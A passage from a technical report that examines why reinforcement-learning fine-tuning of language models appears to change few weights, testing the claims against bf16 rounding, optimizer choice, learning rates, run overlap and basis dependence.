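| SGD | 99.99% | 26.1 | 99.94% | 24.3 |
| SGD with momentum | 99.99% | 25.9 | 99.94% | 24.5 |

RMSProp resembles AdamW in visible sparsity, and SGD with momentum resembles plain SGD, so per-weight scaling accounts for most of the difference between the two pairs. AdamW and SGD also differed in coding, where AdamW left 92.01% of weights unchanged and SGD left 99.94%. In a 500-step run on puzzles that grew harder as the model improved, the figures were 86.69% and 99.84%, respectively. Under PPO, AdamW left 88% to 89% unchanged and SGD left at least 99.9%.

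Despite changing so few weights, SGD matched AdamW on most tests. Its average over six mathematics and science benchmarks ranged from 1.4 points below AdamW's to 2.6 points above, depending on the model and the maximum answer length. On coding, SGD's first-attempt success rate was 8.3 to 8.7 percentage points higher, but after the puzzle training its score was 0.6 to 1.5 points lower. The mathematics tables give no error bars, and a single question on AIME, a 30-problem competition, changes the six-test average by about 0.6 points (this report's arithmetic). The results support rough parity in mathematics more than a clear win for either optimizer.

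Part of the drop in effective rank in the larger model could follow from the small number of visible changes. In a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, 0.01% of the entries is about 1,700, and a matrix with only that many nonzero entries cannot exceed 41% of full rank. In a matrix with 2,048 rows and columns, as in the smaller model, 0.06% is about 2,500 entries, which is enough to allow full rank (this report's arithmetic). The smaller model's low rank therefore suggests that SGD's changes were concentrated in fewer directions, either because they shared rows and columns or because a few were much larger than the rest.

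### Two readings of the SGD result

Adam may enlarge trivial weight changes. SGD reaches similar scores while visibly changing less than 0.1% of the weights in most runs, so the extra 9% or so that AdamW changes might contribute little. This would support the existence of a small functional subnetwork, but update masks made under Adam would then greatly overstate its size.

The other reading is that SGD also moves nearly every weight, but by too little to show after rounding. Mukherjee and colleagues conjecture something similar, that Adam enlarges updates that rounding would otherwise suppress. Their measurements give this considerable support. Most effective rates under Adam are between 1 and 10, so SGD at 0.1 takes steps 10 to 100 times smaller for most weights. A weight of 0.025 would then need 610 to 6,100 steps in one direction before its bf16 copy changed, and even 610 steps is more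 than twice the length of the mathematics runs.

If the effective rates came from the raw average that the optimizer stores, they are too high by a factor of about 4.5 at step 50, because that average starts at zero and is still too low. Correcting for this reduces the number of steps required to between 135 and 1,360. But the same paper found that successive gradients in reinforcement learning had almost no consistent direction. If the directions were random, weights would typically have a net movement of about 0.0000007 to 0.000007 after 270 steps, still below the paper's tolerance of 0.00001 (all these estimates are this report's arithmetic).

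The tolerance can also hide changes that remain after rounding, because it misses small changes to weights below about 0.002 in magnitude. In the five models that Miahi and Belilovsky measured, weights below about 0.001 alone make up roughly 5% of the total. SGD could therefore have changed many more bf16 values than the reported 0.01% or 0.06%, and the uncounted changes could have helped the model's performance.

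The first check should be an exact count of the bf16 values that changed under SGD. Telling the two explanations apart then requires the fp32 master weights from before and after the run, to measure what share of the total squared movement lies in the few visibly changed weights. If those weights account for nearly all of it, SGD concentrated its updates. If the movement is spread thinly across the model, rounding and the tolerance created most of the apparent sparsity.

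Another useful test would compare sparsity between runs that differ only in SGD's learning rate. On Qwen3 8B, rates of 0.1 and 1 reached comparable rewards, while the model learned too little at 0.01 and training crashed at 10. If small steps explain the sparsity, a rate of 1 should produce many more visible weight changes than 0.1 for about the same reward. The paper reports the rewards from this sweep but not the sparsity.

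Muon, a newer optimizer, makes the singular values of each matrix update nearly equal, whereas Adam rescales the step for each weight separately (*Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?*, 2026). Gao and Gao found that Muon's steps were nearly uniform across weights and that almost none crossed a bf16 boundary at a learning rate of 0.000001. A sparse bf16 difference under Muon can therefore come from an update that moves almost every weight by a similar amount.

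The *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) nevertheless cites the sparsity that Mukherjee and colleagues found as a reason to use Muon for reinforcement learning, but it includes no controlled comparison of optimizers. The results of such comparisons also depend on the learning rate. In one test with a 3-billion-weight model in *When Does Muon Help Agentic Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), Muon at a high learning rate learned earlier than a tuned AdamW, but their overall results were nearly identical.

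### Learning-rate sweeps

With Adam, raising the learning rate makes the bf16 update denser. Miahi and Belilovsky varied the rate in GRPO training and found that sparsity fell as the rate rose, whether they compared weights one step apart or several. More than 99% of the gradients were nonzero throughout, so the denser updates did not come from gradients reaching more of the weights.

The sweep could not reach a learning rate high enough to eliminate the sparsity, because training became unstable above about 0.000005. In these experiments, the learning rates at which GRPO worked also left most bf16 values unchanged at each step. Observers could easily attribute this sparsity to reinforcement learning itself, since reinforcement learning restricts developers to the settings that produce it.

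Even fewer weights should change at lower learning rates. The formula that Gao and Gao used to predict that 0.3% to 0.7% of weights change per step at a learning rate of 0.000001 gives 0.13% at 0.0000003. The share falls roughly in proportion to the learning rate because smaller steps can change only smaller weights.

Supervised fine-tuning shows the same dependence on learning rate. *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (Chen, Villar and Hayou, 2026) compared training that kept fp32 master weights with training that updated bf16 weights directly, and calculated how much of each step's expected reduction in loss survived rounding. In supervised fine-tuning of a one-billion-weight Llama model, the surviving fraction grew roughly in proportion to the learning rate before levelling off. With fp16 weights, it levelled off at about one-eighth the learning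 rate, as expected from fp16's three extra fraction bits.

The weight format also affects which learning rate works best. For supervised fine-tuning of a 6.7-billion-weight coding model, the selected rate was about 0.0000076 with fp32 master weights and 0.000061 with direct bf16 updates. Both models then solved 64.0% of a standard set of coding problems. Because learning rates that differ eightfold can produce the same score, an auditor needs to know the weight format as well as the nominal rate.

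### The confounded contrast with supervised fine-tuning

The 2025 survey compared supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning at different learning rates. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) collected the rates used to train the survey's checkpoints. The supervised stages used 0.000005 for Tülu 3 8B, 0.000002 for Tülu 3 70B and 0.00002 for Eurus-2 7B. The PRIME stage that followed for Eurus-2 used 0.0000005, which is 40 times lower. When Mukherjee and colleagues ran DPO on Tülu 3 8B themselves, they also used 0.0000005, a tenth of the rate in its supervised stage.

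Reinforcement-learning and supervised runs often differ in length as well. The PRIME run in the survey had fewer than 400 steps. Chen and colleagues trained for 100 steps in their reinforcement-learning experiment but were still measuring a supervised run at step 3,000. At a learning rate of 0.000002, a weight of 0.025 crosses its rounding threshold after about 30 steps if they all go in the same direction, or typically after about 930 if their directions are random (this report's arithmetic). A supervised run of several thousand steps could therefore change most weights even if its steps largely cancelled out.

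*SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists* (2026) reports an average weight-difference norm of about 0.03 for reinforcement learning and 7.4 for supervised fine-tuning, a ratio of nearly 250. About 20% of weights moved by more than 0.00001 in reinforcement learning, compared with 93% in supervised fine-tuning. A difference in sparsity is unsurprising when the amounts of movement differ this much, and it does not reveal which feature of the training caused it.

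Longer reinforcement-learning runs can also produce dense updates. In the survey by Zhu and colleagues, the 1.5-billion-weight model trained for more than 3,000 steps had the lowest sparsity for reinforcement learning, at 36.3%. DeepSeek-R1-Zero is the main counterexample to a simple account based on the number of steps, since 86.0% of its weights still matched after about 8,000 steps. At a learning rate of 0.000001, full-size steps even in random directions would typically move a weight of 0.025 past the bf16 threshold after 3,700 steps. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's result could be explained by steps that were smaller or largely cancelled each other out, or by a comparison of files in a coarser format such as FP8 (this report's inference).

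Two training runs with the same learning rate and number of steps might still differ in sparsity, because their steps can cancel to different degrees. In *Do We Need Adam?*, Mukherjee and colleagues compared supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (GRPO) on the same 1.7-billion-weight Qwen3 model, with the same AdamW settings, learning rate and batch size. At step 50, they measured the cosine similarity between the current gradient and the running average of earlier gradients, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no alignment. It was 0.997 in supervised fine-tuning and −0.007 in reinforcement learning.

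If those figures held for individual weights throughout a 270-step run at a learning rate of 0.000001, supervised fine-tuning could move a weight of 0.025 by about 0.00027, well past its threshold. In reinforcement learning, steps in random directions would typically leave the weight only about 0.000016 from its starting value, well short of the threshold (this report's arithmetic). Supervised fine-tuning would then give a denser update at the same learning rate and number of steps. This would be a real difference between the training signals, but the unchanged weights would not have to be inert.

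The measurement covers one step of each run and about a quarter of the model's weights. A few weights with very large gradients can dominate a cosine similarity, so a value of 0.997 does not show that most weights had steady gradients. Measuring how often each weight's gradient kept its sign would be more informative.

### Data close to the model's own output

In 2025, Mukherjee and colleagues attributed the sparsity mainly to training on text close to what the model already writes. They argued that learning from a sequence requires little change if the model already gives it high probability. To test this, they looked for sparse updates in supervised fine-tuning and dense ones in DPO.

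| Model as labelled | Training | Data close to the model's output | Weights unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | Rejection-sampling fine-tuning | yes | 91.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | RAFT++ | yes | 69.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B SFT | Supervised fine-tuning | no | 6.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B SFT | DPO | no | 6.8% |
| Zephyr 7B beta | DPO | no | 7.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B DPO | DPO | yes | 81.4% |

In rejection-sampling fine-tuning, a model generates several answers, a filter keeps the good ones, and the model is trained on them as supervised examples. RAFT++ repeats this process with new answers. Both methods produce highly sparse updates, which shows that an update can be sparse without a reinforcement-learning objective. The two dense DPO results suggest that such an objective does not guarantee sparsity either.

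These rows do not isolate the effect of data, though. The paper names Qwen2.5-Math 7B as the starting model for rejection-sampling fine-tuning, but it gives no learning rates for the rejection-sampling models or the dense DPO models. It also does not state which earlier checkpoints it compared the dense DPO models with. If the comparison used the original pretrained model rather than the version just before DPO, the difference would include changes from any supervised stage in between. The labels are also inconsistent, since the text gives 6.8% for Zephyr and the table gives 7.7%.

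If the learning rate were 0.0000005 and the comparison began immediately before DPO, a dense DPO update would be strong evidence that the data has a large effect, and against an explanation based only on rounding and a low learning rate. At that rate, steps in random directions would rarely change a typical weight's bf16 value in a run of ordinary length, so changing 93% of the weights would require fairly steady gradients.

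The mechanism would still have to differ from the one in the 2025 paper. Familiar data may well produce smaller gradients, but Adam largely removes differences in overall gradient size, so data can affect sparsity mainly by changing how consistently the gradients point in one direction. When a model already fits the examples well, the gradients' shared direction may be weak compared with batch-to-batch noise, so the steps cancel. Unfamiliar examples may repeatedly push the model the same way (this report's hypothesis).

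A decisive experiment would start every run from the same model and keep the optimizer, learning rate, number of steps and weight format the same. The runs would train on the model's own correct answers, on another model's answers to the same problems, or with GRPO. For each run, the experiment would count exact bf16 changes and measure movement in the fp32 master weights. Mukherjee and colleagues came close when they profiled supervised fine-tuning and GRPO at the same learning rate, but published gradient statistics for that pair and no sparsity figures.

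## Does the location of changes say more than weight size?

Rounding, small steps and cancelling gradients can explain why few weights visibly change, but not obviously why separate training runs keep changing the same ones. Mukherjee and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues both take this recurrence as evidence of a structure in the pretrained model that guides reinforcement learning. The recurrence could also come from rounding, because small weights have low rounding thresholds and every run from the same starting model begins with the same small weights.

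### Overlap between runs

Mukherjee and colleagues measured overlap as the share of one run's changed weights that also changed in another run. Their chance level is the share of all weights that the other run changed, which is the overlap expected if that run's changes were placed at random.

They first ran DPO twice from the supervised checkpoint of Tülu 3 8B, varying only the random seed. Each run changed 36.7% of the weights, and the overlap was 60.5%. Next they replaced the Tülu preference data with pairs built from a model's answers to mathematics problems. Finally, they compared a DPO run with the PRIME model, both trained from Eurus-2-7B's supervised checkpoint, so that seed, data and algorithm all differed. The overlap was about 1.6 times the chance level when only the seed changed, 1.8 times with different data, and 2.6 times when all three changed (this report's calculation). If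 shared learning produced the overlap, it is odd that the ratio was highest where the runs had least in common. But the maximum possible ratio is also higher when runs change fewer weights.

The group inferred from these results that the pretrained model has a "partially transferable structure". They suggested that developers might find the subnetwork with an algorithm that takes little compute, such as DPO, and reuse it in one that takes much more, such as PPO.

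Zhu and colleagues compared five published models trained from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B with different data and algorithms. They used Jaccard overlap, which divides the number of weights changed in both runs by the number changed in at least one. The average overlap ranged from 0.552 to 0.597 across the seven types of matrix in the model's 13th block, against chance levels of 0.373 to 0.467. If two runs change equally many weights, a Jaccard overlap of 0.58 means 73% of one run's changed weights also changed in the other, compared with 60% by chance (this report's conversion). Two of the five models are versions of ProRL, so they may have more in common than the model they started from.

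### Why a uniform chance level is too low

Both chance levels assume that every weight is equally likely to change. Suppose instead that half the weights change with probability 0.6 and half with probability 0.1, independently in each run. On average, 35% of the weights change in a run, and (0.36 + 0.01)/2 = 18.5% change in both. The expected overlap is 0.185/0.35, or about 53%, against a uniform chance level of 35%. The two runs have learned nothing in common. (This is the report's illustration, with invented probabilities.)

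In general, if p is each weight's probability of changing, independent runs have

expected overlap = mean of p + (variance of p) / (mean of p)

The uniform chance level is only the first term of the expected overlap. Any variation in p across weights adds to the overlap, whatever causes it, and rounding makes p vary. Gao and Gao estimate that the chance of a bf16 value changing in one step is roughly proportional to the learning rate divided by the weight's size, so a weight of 0.005 is about ten times as likely to change as a weight of 0.05.

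A few assumptions are enough to estimate roughly how much overlap weight size could produce by itself. Suppose the weights follow a bell curve centred on zero and the threshold is proportional to weight size. Suppose also that each run moves every weight by a random amount drawn from a single bell curve, and that the movements in one run are unrelated to those in the other.

Take the case where half the weights change. Thresholds and movements must then have the same typical size. A weight changes in both runs only if its threshold is the smallest of three numbers (the threshold and the two movements), which happens a third of the time. So two thirds of the weights changed in one run also change in the other, against a uniform chance level of one half. For runs that change shares d₁ and d₂ of the weights, with angles in radians,

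share changed in both = d₁ + d₂ − (2/π) arccos[cos(πd₁/2) × cos(πd₂/2)]

The table compares this size-only model with the published measurements. The third column is the report's own calculation.

| Comparison | Uniform chance | Weight size alone | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO runs with different seeds, overlap | 36.7% | 59% | 60.5% |
| DPO runs with different data, overlap | 14.6% | 29% | 26.7% |
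| DPO run and PRIME run, overlap | 23.0% | 60% | 59.1% |
| Five runs, query matrix, Jaccard | 0.430 | 0.55 | 0.580 |
| Five runs, value matrix, Jaccard | 0.467 | 0.57 | 0.597 |
| Five runs, attention output matrix, Jaccard | 0.373 | 0.52 | 0.552 |

The first three rows use the exact bf16 thresholds and the group's tolerance of 0.00001. They assume weights with a standard deviation of 0.02, in line with the medians that Miahi and Belilovsky found in other models. Standard deviations from 0.015 to 0.03 give 58% to 61% in the first row, 28% to 31% in the second, and 55% to 66% in the third.

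So weight size alone could produce nearly all of the overlap that Mukherjee and colleagues found, and roughly four fifths of the excess over uniform chance that Zhu and colleagues found. The match may be close partly because errors in the model cancel, since real matrices do not follow a single bell curve and Adam does not move every weight by the same typical amount. The runs may still have shared more than their starting weights, but an overlap of 60% against 37% is about what one would see if they had not, so it is not evidence of a common subnetwork.

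Unused vocabulary can also create overlap between runs, regardless of rounding or the task. In supervised and DPO runs on a 7-billion-weight Qwen model with fp32 master weights, Shiromani found 4.3% to 4.5% of the weights unchanged and attributed them to vocabulary entries that the training text never used. Those weights really were untouched, and would be in any run whose text left out the same tokens.

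### Same places, different directions

A mask also leaves out the direction each weight moved. Wu and colleagues compared two pairs of reinforcement-learning models, one pair with 1.5 billion weights per model and the other with 7 billion. Both models in each pair came from the same base, but the cosine similarity of their weight differences was close to zero in nearly every layer.

One of those models, DeepScaleR, is also among the five that Zhu and colleagues compared. If two equally dense updates share 70% of their positions, have entries of similar size, and move every shared weight in the same direction, their cosine would be near 0.7. A cosine near zero means that they moved only about half of the shared weights in the same direction (this report's arithmetic).

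Wu and colleagues conclude that each run finds its own "shortcut", but random movement would also produce nearly orthogonal updates. Near-orthogonality does not exclude a small common component either. In a matrix with 16.8 million entries, two unrelated updates typically have a cosine of only about 0.0002, so a cosine of 0.02 would suggest something shared even though it would look like zero on a chart. The result does rule out that most of the movement is common to both runs, which a reader might assume on seeing two similar masks.

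### Stripes

Zhu and colleagues counted how many of the five runs had changed each position in a matrix. The resulting maps show bands that run along rows in the query, key and value matrices of attention (the mechanism by which a token draws on other tokens) and along columns in the attention output matrix. Llama 3.1 8B and a 24-billion-weight Mistral model show similar patterns.

The researchers also did one training run of their own, at a learning rate of 0.000001, and measured the share of changed weights in each row and column after 240, 720 and 1,200 updates. More weights changed as training went on, but the peaks and troughs stayed in place and matched the bands in the five published models. The pattern was much weaker along the other axis (columns of the query matrix, rows of the output matrix).

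The bands are better evidence of structure than the overlap figures, since weights of random size scattered evenly through a matrix would give no bands. But they don't show what kind of structure it is, because rounding alone produces bands, in the same rows in every run, if some rows of the pretrained matrix hold smaller weights than others. Under the size-only model, when half of an ordinary row has changed, a row with weights half as large would show 70% changed and a row with weights twice as large would show 30%. Earlier in training, when an ordinary row shows 20%, those two rows would show 37% and 10% (this report's arithmetic). The peaks would persist while the density grew, as Zhu and colleagues observed, so their persistence can't be used to choose between the explanations.

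Gradients could also produce bands. In *What Should We Freeze?*, a study of selective fine-tuning, Aguilar (2026) derives the gradient for a linear layer y = Wx. For one use of the layer, the gradient of the weight in row i and column j is gᵢxⱼ, where gᵢ is the gradient at output i and xⱼ is the activity of input j. Weights in the same row therefore share the factor gᵢ, and weights in the same column share xⱼ. Since Adam's step size depends more on how steady a gradient is than on how large it is, weights in a row whose gᵢ keeps its sign could change more than those in neighbouring rows. Such bands would also appear in fp32. They would reflect real changes to the weights, though the cause might be how the model processes text in general rather than anything specific to the reward.

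Plotting each row's average weight size beside the share of its weights that changed would help. Zhu and colleagues instead compare the bands with principal weights.

### Do updates avoid principal weights?

Zhu and colleagues find principal weights by rebuilding each pretrained matrix from its strongest singular directions and selecting the positions with the largest entries. They use these positions as a stand-in for high-curvature directions, which reinforcement learning avoids according to their theory. They then compare the share of changed weights that are principal with the share of all weights in the matrix that are principal.

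They report that, compared with chance, changed weights fall less often in the principal set and more often among the smallest weights. They also report that much of the remaining overlap with the principal set comes from weights that are both principal and small, so the overlap drops considerably when those weights are removed.

Rounding would produce all three results. In the size-only model with half the weights changed, 75% of the smaller half change and 25% of the larger half. Principal weights have large entries in the approximation, so they tend to be large in the original matrix too. In an example constructed for this report, the principal set covers half the matrix and 70% of its members come from the larger half, so 40% of principal weights change, below the overall rate of 50%. Without the members from the smaller half, the rate falls to 25%. The last comparison needs care in any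 case, because a smaller set contains fewer changed weights by chance alone. In this example, the share of changed weights that fall in the set drops from 40% to 17.5%, but the share expected by chance also drops, from 50% to 35%.

Zhu and colleagues attribute the overlap with small weights to those weights' low resistance to tiny updates, and they count weight size as part of the pretrained model's geometry. On that broad definition, they are right that the pretrained model determines where changes appear. But then curvature isn't needed to explain the location. The same paper's images of agent models, where bands of changed weights lie between bands of principal weights, are ambiguous in the same way, because bands of small weights would lie there too.

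The paper contrasts this with supervised fine-tuning, which it says targets principal weights, but its support for that claim is mainly citations of fine-tuning methods that deliberately train those weights. These methods don't show where ordinary supervised fine-tuning changes weights. A supervised update that changed 97% of the weights would almost certainly overlap with any large set of them. If its changes fell on principal weights more often than chance, that would be informative, because rounding biases the measured changes away from those weights.

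Direct measurements of curvature do not support the avoidance claim. Shiromani calculated how much an update changes a model's output probabilities, relative to random weight changes of the same size. Released reinforcement-learning updates scored between 388 and 1,508, so they lie along directions of far higher curvature than random ones. In experiments on a 0.5-billion-weight Qwen model with fp32 master weights, GRPO scored about 256 when the weights had moved by 0.13% of their norm. Supervised fine-tuning scored 35 to 59 at about the same distance, so its updates followed directions of lower curvature than GRPO's. However, the two methods used different training data, and the experiments did not test principal weights.

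### Controls that would separate the explanations

The cheapest control is a chance level matched on weight size. The rounding threshold depends only on a weight's bf16 exponent, so a researcher can group the weights of each matrix by exponent and calculate

expected overlap = Σ n_b p_b q_b / Σ n_b p_b

where n_b is the number of weights in group b, and p_b and q_b are the shares of the group that changed in the first and second run. In the toy model with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.1, this gives 53%, so a measured 53% would count as no excess at all. The same grouping works for stripes (shuffle the mask among weights with equal exponents and see whether the bands survive) and for principal weights (compare them with other weights in their group). It needs nothing beyond published checkpoints and an exact test of equality.

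No one appears to have published this comparison for the overlap between reinforcement-learning runs, the stripes or the principal weights. The closest work concerns how many weights change, not which ones. Singh used weight sizes alone to calculate what share of a robot-control model's weights an update of a given size could not alter, then checked the resulting curve against the actual share every 100 training steps. In one model, an update of 0.00001 was too small to change 88% of the weights in the part that controls the robot's actions.

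Size matching would overcorrect if training moved small weights further for reasons unrelated to rounding, because the matched chance level would include that effect. Comparing fp32 displacement (how far each master weight moved) instead of masks avoids this problem. If two runs share a common structure, they should move the same weights far, even among weights of equal size. If reinforcement learning avoids principal weights, they should account for less of the total squared movement than other weights of their size. Weight decay should be off, because it moves large weights more. This test requires saved master weights, and no published overlap figure seems to use them.

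Shiromani's experiments measured whether the larger movements within each matrix fall on sensitive weights, those with high Fisher information. A score of 1 means no preference. In supervised runs at a learning rate of 0.0000005, the score was 0.4 to 1.4 with fp32 master weights. With the same data and seed but weights stored only in bf16, it rose to between 9.8 and 14.3, because only small weights could move. Precision alone had created an apparent strong preference for sensitive weights. This setting is harsher than ordinary reinforcement learning, which keeps master weights. GRPO with fp32 master weights scored 1.3 to 1.5, so a mild preference for sensitive weights remains without rounding.

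Zhang and colleagues have the strongest evidence of a pattern in location that rounding cannot create, because they measured gradients directly. The set of sensitive weights is also stable. About 73% of the most sensitive 1% before training were still in the top 1% after 1,000 steps, compared with 1% expected by chance. Their finding that the largest gradients fall on these weights is harder to interpret. They estimated each gradient from a limited sample of answers, and the sampling noise in such an estimate grows with the weight's sensitivity. Sensitive weights would therefore show large estimated gradients even if the true average gradient were zero everywhere (this report's reasoning). This noise also reaches the optimizer and moves weights, but it doesn't teach the model anything.

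The third control keeps the size and position of every change but shuffles the signs, so that each weight moves up or down at random. If location carried most of an update's effect, the shuffled version should retain much of it. Shiromani did run this control, on released models. Real reinforcement-learning updates affected the output probabilities 264 to 1,226 times as much as their shuffled versions. Placing the larger changes where training had put them, rather than at random within each matrix, made a difference of at most a factor of two, and bf16 storage may have inflated that figure. The test measures how much the outputs shift, not whether the answers improve, and it does not compare separate runs. The results indicate that most of an update's effect depends on how the changes combine, which an update mask does not record.

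Aguilar's layer equation supports the same conclusion. Changing a weight by δ changes its output by δxⱼ, regardless of the weight's size. A hidden change in a large weight therefore affects an fp32 model as much as an equal, visible change in a small weight that multiplies the same input.

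## Do the findings depend on the coordinates?

An update mask records which individual weights changed, but those weights depend on the basis, the set of axes used to write a matrix. Many different sets of weights give a model exactly the same outputs. If an update changes few weights in one basis and nearly all of them in another, the small count in the first basis reflects the choice of axes as much as the training.

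### One change in two bases

Suppose training changes a single weight in a matrix with two rows and two columns. With a semicolon between the rows, the weight difference is

ΔW = (e, 0; 0, 0)

Now rotate the input and output axes by 45 degrees. The rotation matrix is R = (1, −1; 1, 1)/√2, and the same update becomes

R ΔW Rᵀ = (e/2, e/2; e/2, e/2)

The update sparsity has fallen from 75% to zero. The rank is still 1, and the only nonzero singular value is still e. The norm is still e because the squares of the four e/2 entries add up to e².

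Rounding can reverse the effect. If all four weights are near 0.025 in both bases, their bf16 rounding threshold is about 0.000061. A researcher would count one changed weight in the first basis, where one weight moves by 0.0001, and none in the second, where each weight moves by only 0.00005 (this report's arithmetic).

Reordering or rescaling the axes has different effects from rotating them. The table assumes that a researcher applies the same change to both sets of weights, from before and after training, and it ignores rounding (this report's reasoning).

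| Property of the update | Reordering | Rescaling | Rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of zeros | same | same | changes |
| Positions of the zeros | move | same | change |
| Norm and singular values | same | change | same |
| Rank | same | same | same |

Only some of the measurements behind the view that pretrained geometry steers the updates are independent of the coordinates. Rotating the coordinates preserves principal angles and spectral drift, but not update sparsity, mask overlap, stripes or principal weights. Principal weights are identified by the positions of the largest entries in the low-rank approximation, and these positions depend on the axes even though the strongest singular directions rotate with the matrix.

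### Which axes the architecture fixes

Only some of these changes to the weights leave a transformer's outputs the same. In *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025) sort the function-preserving changes into classes.

A feed-forward layer computes W₂ φ(W₁x), where the nonlinear function φ acts on each neuron separately. Reordering the rows of W₁ and the columns of W₂ in the same way therefore doesn't change the output. An attention layer adds up the results of parallel units called heads, so the order of the heads doesn't matter either.

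Rotation is possible inside a head. The value matrix turns each token into a vector V, the head averages these vectors using attention weights A, and the output matrix W_O maps the result back. For any rotation R,

(A V R)(Rᵀ W_O) = A V W_O

*Beyond the Permutation Symmetry of Transformers* (2025) attributes this freedom to the lack of an element-wise nonlinear function between the two matrices. Any invertible matrix can replace R if its inverse replaces Rᵀ. *On a group of invariances in a class of functions* (2026) concludes that the outputs determine only the product of the value and output matrices.

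In most current models, the query and key matrices, which determine how much each token attends to the others, can be rotated less freely than the value and output matrices. These models mark a token's position by rotating pairs of coordinates, and *GaugeQuant* (2026) shows that any further rotation must stay within those pairs. In a head with 128 coordinates, that leaves 64 free angles for queries and keys, compared with 8,128 for values and outputs (this report's arithmetic). *GaugeQuant* also notes that the weights cannot fully absorb a rotation of the feed-forward neurons. The nonlinearity fixes the coordinates there, except for the order of the neurons.

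The remaining axis belongs to the residual stream, the running vector that every layer reads from and adds to. RMSNorm, the normalization used in Llama and Qwen, divides this vector by a measure of its length, which rotation does not change. Theus and colleagues show that applying the same rotation to the stream throughout the model preserves the outputs, once the normalization gains are multiplied into the neighbouring matrices.

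These rules bear on the stripes that Zhu and colleagues found. The striped rows of the value matrix and columns of the output matrix correspond to coordinates inside a head, which the architecture doesn't fix. Rotating these coordinates could blur the stripes within a head without changing the model's behavior, but differences between whole heads would remain. The stripes in the query and key matrices depend less on the choice of coordinates, because position encoding ties their coordinates into fixed pairs (this report's reasoning).

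### Neuron order in related and unrelated models

Reordering is a serious problem when comparing models that started from different random weights. Such models may have similar neurons in different places, so subtracting their weights directly would compare unrelated neurons. In *Git Re-Basin*, Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022) developed three algorithms that reorder one network's units to match another's. After matching two separately trained image classifiers, they could move in a straight line from one set of weights to the other without raising the loss. Without the matching, the weights in between generally give much worse accuracy, according to the summary of their results in *Robustness and Regularization in Hierarchical Re-Basin* (2025).

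For transformers, reordering alone is often not enough. Theus and colleagues also aligned rotations, and found paths with little or no rise in loss between separately trained GPT-2 models. *Training-Free Transformer Merging via Sequential Local Operator Alignment* (2026) describes a similar method that rotates one model's attention heads toward another's before averaging them.

A model and its fine-tuned version rarely have this problem, because they start with every neuron in the same place. For two unrelated neurons with weight vectors of equal length to trade places, each would have to move by about 141% of that length. Reinforcement learning moved DeepScaleR's weights by about 0.07% of their norm in total (the comparison is this report's arithmetic). The subtraction therefore compares each neuron with its own earlier version. Whether the axes that the two versions share have any special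 meaning is still an open question.

*The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (Singh, 2026) gives direct evidence on this point. Copies fine-tuned from the public GPT-2-small weights could be averaged without raising the loss. Singh also trained two small models from scratch with Adam, starting them as rotated versions of each other. Averaging these two raised the loss by 0.052, even after Singh rotated one to fit the other.

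### Rescaling can move the apparent change

*Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (2017) argued that how flat the loss looks around a network's weights cannot by itself explain how well the network performs, because rescaling the weights can change this flatness without changing the outputs. In a network of rectified linear units, which pass positive inputs unchanged and turn negative ones into zero, multiplying one layer's weights by a positive number and dividing the next layer's by the same number leaves the outputs the same.

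The value and output matrices of an attention head allow the same rescaling. Suppose the weights in both are 0.025, and a developer multiplies the value weights by 4 and divides the output weights by 4 before training. The model's outputs don't change. At a learning rate of 0.000001, full-size steps in one direction give these figures (this report's arithmetic):

| | Value weight | Output weight |
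|---|---|---|
| Size before rescaling | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| Steps until the bf16 value changes | 61 | 61 |
| Size after rescaling | 0.1 | 0.00625 |
| Steps until the bf16 value changes | 244 | 15 |

After 100 steady steps, the original model would show changes in both matrices, and the rescaled model would show them only in the output matrix. After 50 steps, the original would show no changes, while every output weight in the rescaled model would have changed. An auditor comparing the two pairs of files might conclude that training had acted in different places, although the two models behaved identically when training began.

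The rescaling also affects training. Adam still changes each weight by about 0.000001 per step, but that change is now a larger fraction of the output weight and a smaller fraction of the value weight. If both weights increase, their product grows about 2.1 times as fast as before.

SGD is even more sensitive to rescaling. Multiplying the value weights by 4 divides their gradients, and therefore their steps, by 4. It also multiplies the threshold for a visible change by 4, so these weights need 16 times as many steps to show one. The output weights need one-sixteenth as many. These figures are this report's own calculations.

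The same reasoning applies to normalization gains, which look almost untouched after reinforcement learning. Suppose a gain is 1.0 and the weights that multiply its output are 0.025. Dividing the gain by 64 and multiplying those weights by 64 preserves the outputs. By this report's arithmetic, the gain would then need about 61 steady upward steps to show a change instead of 3,900, while the matrix weights would need 3,900 instead of 61. The normalization layer would look heavily trained and the matrices untouched.

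A measure that depends on scale can still be useful. *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (2026) treats invariance to rescaling as desirable rather than required, partly because rescaling is only one of many ways to change the weights without changing the function. But it is a mistake to treat a count of changed weights in one basis as a fact about what the model learned.

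### Why Adam depends on the basis

Rotating the axes doesn't change the model that SGD produces. The gradient rotates with the weights, so each step is a rotated version of the step SGD would have taken without rotation. Maes, Mitliagkas and colleagues (2024) prove this in *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* and point out that Adam lacks this property because it scales each coordinate separately.

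Devender Singh attributes the problem to squaring the entries of the gradient. Squaring them and then rotating gives a different result from rotating first and then squaring. Reordering the entries or flipping their signs is harmless because the result is the same whether this is done before or after squaring.

Adam's dependence on the coordinates can affect how sparse an update is. Suppose two weights have gradients of 1 and 0.1. Adam's first step moves each of them by the learning rate η. If the coordinates are rotated by 45 degrees, the gradient's entries become about 0.64 and 0.78, and Adam moves each new coordinate by η. In the original axes, this step moves the first weight by 1.41η and the second not at all, so running Adam in the rotated coordinates turns a dense update into a sparse one. SGD would move the weights by η and 0.1η whichever coordinates it used (this report's arithmetic).

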